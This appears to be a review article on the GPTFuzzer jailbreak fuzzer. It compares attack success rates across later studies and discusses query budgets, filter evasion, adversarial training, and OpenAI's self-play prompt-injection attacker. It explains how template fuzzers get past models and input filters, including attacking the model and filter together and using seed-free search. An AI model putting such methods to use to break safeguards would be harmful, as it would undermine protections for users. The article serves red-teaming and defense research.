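Except in the transfer tests, the researchers chose the best templates using the same 100 questions on which they measured the reported ASR. *Comparison requires valid measurement* classes GPTFuzzer's top-1 ASR as a best-of-many figure, which generally rises with the number of templates tried. If 20 templates each had a true success rate of 50% and their results were independent, the luckiest would score about 59% on 100 questions. The comparison with hand-written templates is also uneven because it sets the best of 77 against the best of about 500 from GPTFuzzer. Selecting the best templates this way is unlikely to explain a rise from 20% to 60% on Llama-2, but it probably adds some points to the reported figures. The transfer tests avoid this problem because they score templates on different questions from those used to choose them.

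GPTFuzzer's design works well for finding weaknesses, because one confirmed jailbreak proves that a weakness exists. It is less suited to measuring how robust a model is. On the same model and the same 46 resistant questions, the fuzzer succeeded on between 21 and all 46, depending on the seeds. A low success rate may therefore only mean that the tester started with poor seeds or stopped too early.

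Neither round tested whether a developer could use the results to make a model safer. Yu and colleagues propose adding the templates to a model's training data, but they did not train a model on them and then fuzz it again.

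## Independent comparisons and use in making models more robust

Other researchers have run GPTFuzzer with their own questions and judges, usually with far fewer queries than Yu and colleagues allowed. One group also trained a model on the output of an improved version to test whether the model would resist further attacks.

### Results with small budgets

*A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared nine attacks and seven defences on three models, using 60 harmful questions. GPTFuzzer succeeded on all 60 questions with both GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7B, while PAIR succeeded on 48 with GPT-3.5 and 57 with Vicuna-7B. On Llama-2-7B, GPTFuzzer succeeded on 26 and PAIR on 44.

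Hand-written templates beat both methods on Llama-2, succeeding on 50 of 60 questions. They had more attempts at each question, with 385 prompts (77 templates sent five times each) compared with 75 for GPTFuzzer. But they also had a higher success rate per prompt, 3.3% compared with GPTFuzzer's 1.7%, so rewriting the templates seems to have made them worse on average on this model.

Seventy-five queries are too few to try one variant of each seed, so the search had probably barely started. Yu and colleagues used an average of 345 queries per question on Llama-2.

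The judge in this study was GPTFuzzer's own classifier with some further training, so it may have made some of the same errors as the classifier used in the search. Before that training, the classifier correctly classified 90.1% of the replies that Xu and colleagues labelled by hand, compared with 96% in its original validation.

Two later studies also measured how often the models answer harmful questions without any jailbreak. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, asked each of 160 questions once without a jailbreak and allowed GPTFuzzer up to 50 rewrites per question. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, used 100 questions and gave GPTFuzzer 80 queries for each. They also sent each plain question 80 times and counted it as a success if any attempt succeeded.

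| Model | GPTFuzzer (Chu and colleagues) | Plain question, once | GPTFuzzer (Luo and Han) | Plain question, 80 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 52% | 73% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41% | 31% | 39% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 39% | 79% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 44% | 69% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 41% | 38% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 34% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 49% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | – | 1% | 9% |

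Luo and Han found that repeating a question without a template got more answers from Vicuna and Claude Sonnet 4 than GPTFuzzer did, and almost as many from GPT-3.5. The templates clearly helped on Llama-2 and GPT-4o, where repetition does not explain GPTFuzzer's results.

Templates can also make a model less likely to answer. Chu and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1 recognises jailbreak texts and refuses questions it would otherwise answer. This matters most for mild questions. Without a jailbreak, the nine models in their study answered 94% of questions about hiding the use of AI, but only 3% of those about illegal activities. The 17 attacks tested raised the figure for illegal activities to 42% on average. An overall ASR therefore hides much of what an attack adds on serious questions.

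The studies report very different success rates on Llama-3.1-8B, 25% and 79%. They used different questions and judges, and they also generated replies differently. Luo and Han sampled replies at random, which gives an attack more chances to succeed, while Chu and colleagues took the model's most likely reply to each prompt. On Llama-2, the three studies report similar rates of 39%, 41% and 43%, all far below the 90% that Yu and colleagues reached with 500 queries per question.

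### Queries spent on failing templates

Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Amazon Web Services wanted a tool that could produce jailbreaks in bulk for testing and training. They chose GPTFuzzer as the best fit, found it too slow, and built an improved version. Their paper, *TURBOFUZZLLM*, compares the two on 200 questions from *HarmBench*, using the same judge and the same model to rewrite templates. GPTFuzzer also received some of the practical improvements, such as dropping a question once any template had worked on it.

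With 4,000 queries in total, the results were:

| Target | GPTFuzzer | TurboFuzzLLM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 98% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 34% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | 36% | 100% |

This budget allows an average of 20 queries per question. GPTFuzzer tries every new template on every remaining question, so if few questions drop out, 4,000 queries are enough for only about 20 templates. TurboFuzzLLM abandons a template after a run of failures on 10% of the questions. A useless template then uses about 20 queries instead of 200, so the same budget is enough to try up to ten times as many templates.

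Goel and colleagues measured the effect of each change by removing it and attacking GPT-4o again. Without early stopping, the ASR fell from 98% to 31%, close to GPTFuzzer's 28%. Early stopping probably helps less than this drop suggests, because TurboFuzzLLM also has a warm-up stage that tries the original templates on all the questions. If it starts from about as many seeds as GPTFuzzer, the warm-up without early stopping would use most or all of the 4,000 queries before fuzzing began. Removing both early stopping and the warm-up gave an ASR of 42%, which is a fairer estimate.

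Wasted queries therefore account for much, but not all, of the gap. TurboFuzzLLM also has five more ways of changing templates, some of which imitate the most successful templates found so far. Without these five, its ASR was 54%. The researchers did not test GPTFuzzer with early stopping as its only change, so how much each difference contributed remains uncertain.

TurboFuzzLLM also replaces GPTFuzzer's rules for choosing templates and mutation operators with rules that learn from earlier results. Returning to tree search for templates lowered the ASR from 98% to 72%, and choosing operators at random lowered it to 75%. Undoing both changes gave 76%. Undoing both should not work better than undoing one, so the results probably vary by at least a few points between runs. The drop with tree search is still large enough to suggest that it is a poor choice when queries are limited.

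With a larger limit of 20,000 queries, GPTFuzzer's ASR on GPT-4o rose considerably, to 69%, while TurboFuzzLLM's reached 100%. At that limit, GPTFuzzer needed about 144 queries per jailbroken question and TurboFuzzLLM about 29. Yu and colleagues had acknowledged that their method needs many queries, and Goel and colleagues show that a simple stopping rule can avoid many of them.

### Seeds that make attacks recognisable

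GPTFuzzer's dependence on human-written seeds, which Yu and colleagues also acknowledged, makes its templates easier for a filter to recognise.

Xu and colleagues collected the prompts that had worked on each undefended model and checked how many would get past each defence. On GPT-3.5, the open-source scanner LLM Guard let through 5% of GPTFuzzer's prompts but 99% of PAIR's. It let through 21% of GPTFuzzer's prompts on Vicuna and none on Llama-2. It also accepted 99% of 805 harmless inputs. OpenAI's moderation service was far less useful, letting through between 77% and 87% of GPTFuzzer's prompts on the three models.

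Chu and colleagues found the same contrast with Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that screens incoming prompts. The classifier reduced GPTFuzzer's average ASR over nine models from 58% to 1%, but PAIR's only from 64% to 56%. With eight defences combined, GPTFuzzer's ASR fell to zero and PAIR's to 16%. They attribute the difference to GPTFuzzer's seeds, because other attacks that start from known jailbreaks did just as badly.

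These results show that a filter can stop templates found on an unprotected model. They are weaker evidence that it would stop a fuzzer that attacks the filtered system directly. Xu and colleagues replayed attacks that had already succeeded, so the search could not adapt to the filter. GPTFuzzer could instead treat the model and filter as a single target and keep the templates that get past both.

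A later fuzzer, *PAPILLON* (2025), starts with an empty seed pool instead of known jailbreaks. Gong, Li and colleagues report that it achieves an attack success rate of over 80% on GPT-4.

### Training a model on successful attacks

Goel and colleagues tested whether fuzzing results can make a model safer. They took 1,171 prompts that had jailbroken Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, and paired each with a safe reply that Gemma had given to the underlying question. They then trained Gemma on these pairs and fuzzed it again with TurboFuzzLLM.

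After training, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 26%, and the average number of queries per jailbreak rose from about 7 to 76. The fuzzer still found 26 working templates, compared with 30 before training, but they succeeded on only 52 questions instead of 200, so each template was much less useful.

The test does not show how well this resistance extends to new questions. The training data included 200 prompts from the original fuzzing run, one for each of the 200 questions the researchers later used to test the model. The templates in the second run could be new, but the model had already been trained on a safe reply to every question.

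The other 971 training prompts came from trying the original templates on 100 further questions. When the researchers replayed those templates on the same questions, at least one still worked on 35 of them, down from all 100. This is a weak result because the training data included the prompts that had worked the first time. The best single template's success rate fell from 75% to 16%.

Goel and colleagues did not report whether the trained model refused more harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero, so the fall to 26% does not by itself show that the model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Luo and Han measured this side effect for several combinations of filters, using 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. On two recent small models that refused none of these prompts without filters, the combinations blocked between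 1.2% and 8.0% of them.

The researchers also did not compare the fuzzer's output with other training data. The original hand-written templates, paired with the same safe replies, might have worked just as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence for training on jailbreaks in general than for using a fuzzer to find them.

Resistance to one kind of attack may also offer little protection against another. Goel and colleagues tested R2D2, a model that the *HarmBench* team had trained to resist GCG. Two variants of GCG succeeded on at most 0.5% of the questions, but TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 99.5%. R2D2 had learned to resist strings of odd tokens but not readable templates. Gemma's training could have left it vulnerable to strings of odd tokens, but the researchers tested the trained model only with their own fuzzer and its templates.

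### Training attackers and defenders together

OpenAI's GPT-Red (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) replaces a fixed collection of attacks with an attacker that keeps learning. It mainly addresses prompt injection. Typically, a third party plants instructions, such as an order to send out private data, in a web page or email that a model reads while working for a user. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user.

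The attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained by self-play, which means that attacker and defenders improve by competing with each other. One round works as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender model, a place for the attack and a goal for the attacker.
2. The attacker writes an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it as often as its budget allows.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing a file that a real attacker could not reach.
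4. The program inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue its task. The attacker earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender if it resists and completes the task.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

When trained against only one defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow set of attacks. Training against many defenders led it to search for weaknesses specific to each one. The whole run used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model.

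In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues compared self-play with training against fixed attackers, including one that could test and revise its attacks. Self-play produced the most robust defenders. Amazon's experiment with Gemma is closer to the fixed approach, because it trained the model once on a finished set of prompts.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's ASR against that model was below 4% in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the competition; one apparent success turned out to be a grading error. It resisted 95.9% of injections that imitate a model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%. On the hardest attacks and types of task that the researchers had kept out of training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

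These results provide less evidence about jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks received less training than prompt injections, and their main results for GPT-5.6 concern injections. GPT-Red did train on jailbreaks, and its reward for one depended on how close the reply came to a fully harmful answer, which gives more guidance than GPTFuzzer's verdict of 1 or 0. Wallace and colleagues say they also measured needless refusals, but they give no figures.

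They criticise earlier search methods, citing GPTFuzzer among others, for often needing access to a model's internals, using many queries and transferring poorly to new models. GPTFuzzer doesn't need access to internals, only the target's replies. GPT-Red often receives more information than that, including the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. GPTFuzzer does use many queries, as Amazon's results confirm. Yu and colleagues' own results on transfer were mixed.

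Another objection in the same paper is that a model trained on any fixed set of attacks can learn to resist those patterns while remaining vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Running GPTFuzzer again after each round of training would partly address this, but its rewriting model would not learn from one round to the next.

### Success rates on recent models

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three of Anthropic's Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. The study used PAIR; TAP, a relative of PAIR that explores several lines of revision at once; a persuasion method that rewords a request without using feedback; and a set of fixed disguises, including encodings and role-play. It did not test GPTFuzzer.

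A reply counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (partial runs) | 7.66% | 4.70% | – |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |

The strict panel lowers these rates considerably. For TAP and persuasion combined, the ASR on Fable 5.1 would have been 9.91% if one judge's vote were enough and 4.11% if all five had to agree. The panel also reviewed only replies that an earlier automatic judge had flagged, so it could not catch any jailbreaks that judge had missed.

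Refusals to engage explain part of the difference between models. Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of the TAP and persuasion attempts, and an empty reply cannot be harmful. Among TAP attempts that got an answer, the success rates were 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may also have affected its rate.

All these rates are far below the top-5 ASR of about 90% that Yu and colleagues reported on Claude 2 in 2023. Some of the gap must come from differences in the attacks, questions and judges, so it does not measure how much Claude has improved. Fixed disguises rarely worked, which suggests that GPTFuzzer's original seeds would do badly on these models, but this does not show how well rewritten versions would do.

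When Luo and Han gave TAP and GPTFuzzer 80 queries per question on the older Claude Sonnet 4, TAP succeeded on 17% of the questions and GPTFuzzer on 1%, so TAP's results can't be used to estimate GPTFuzzer's. They left the strongest commercial models out of their main comparison, partly because the attacks had scored close to zero on those models in pilot runs.
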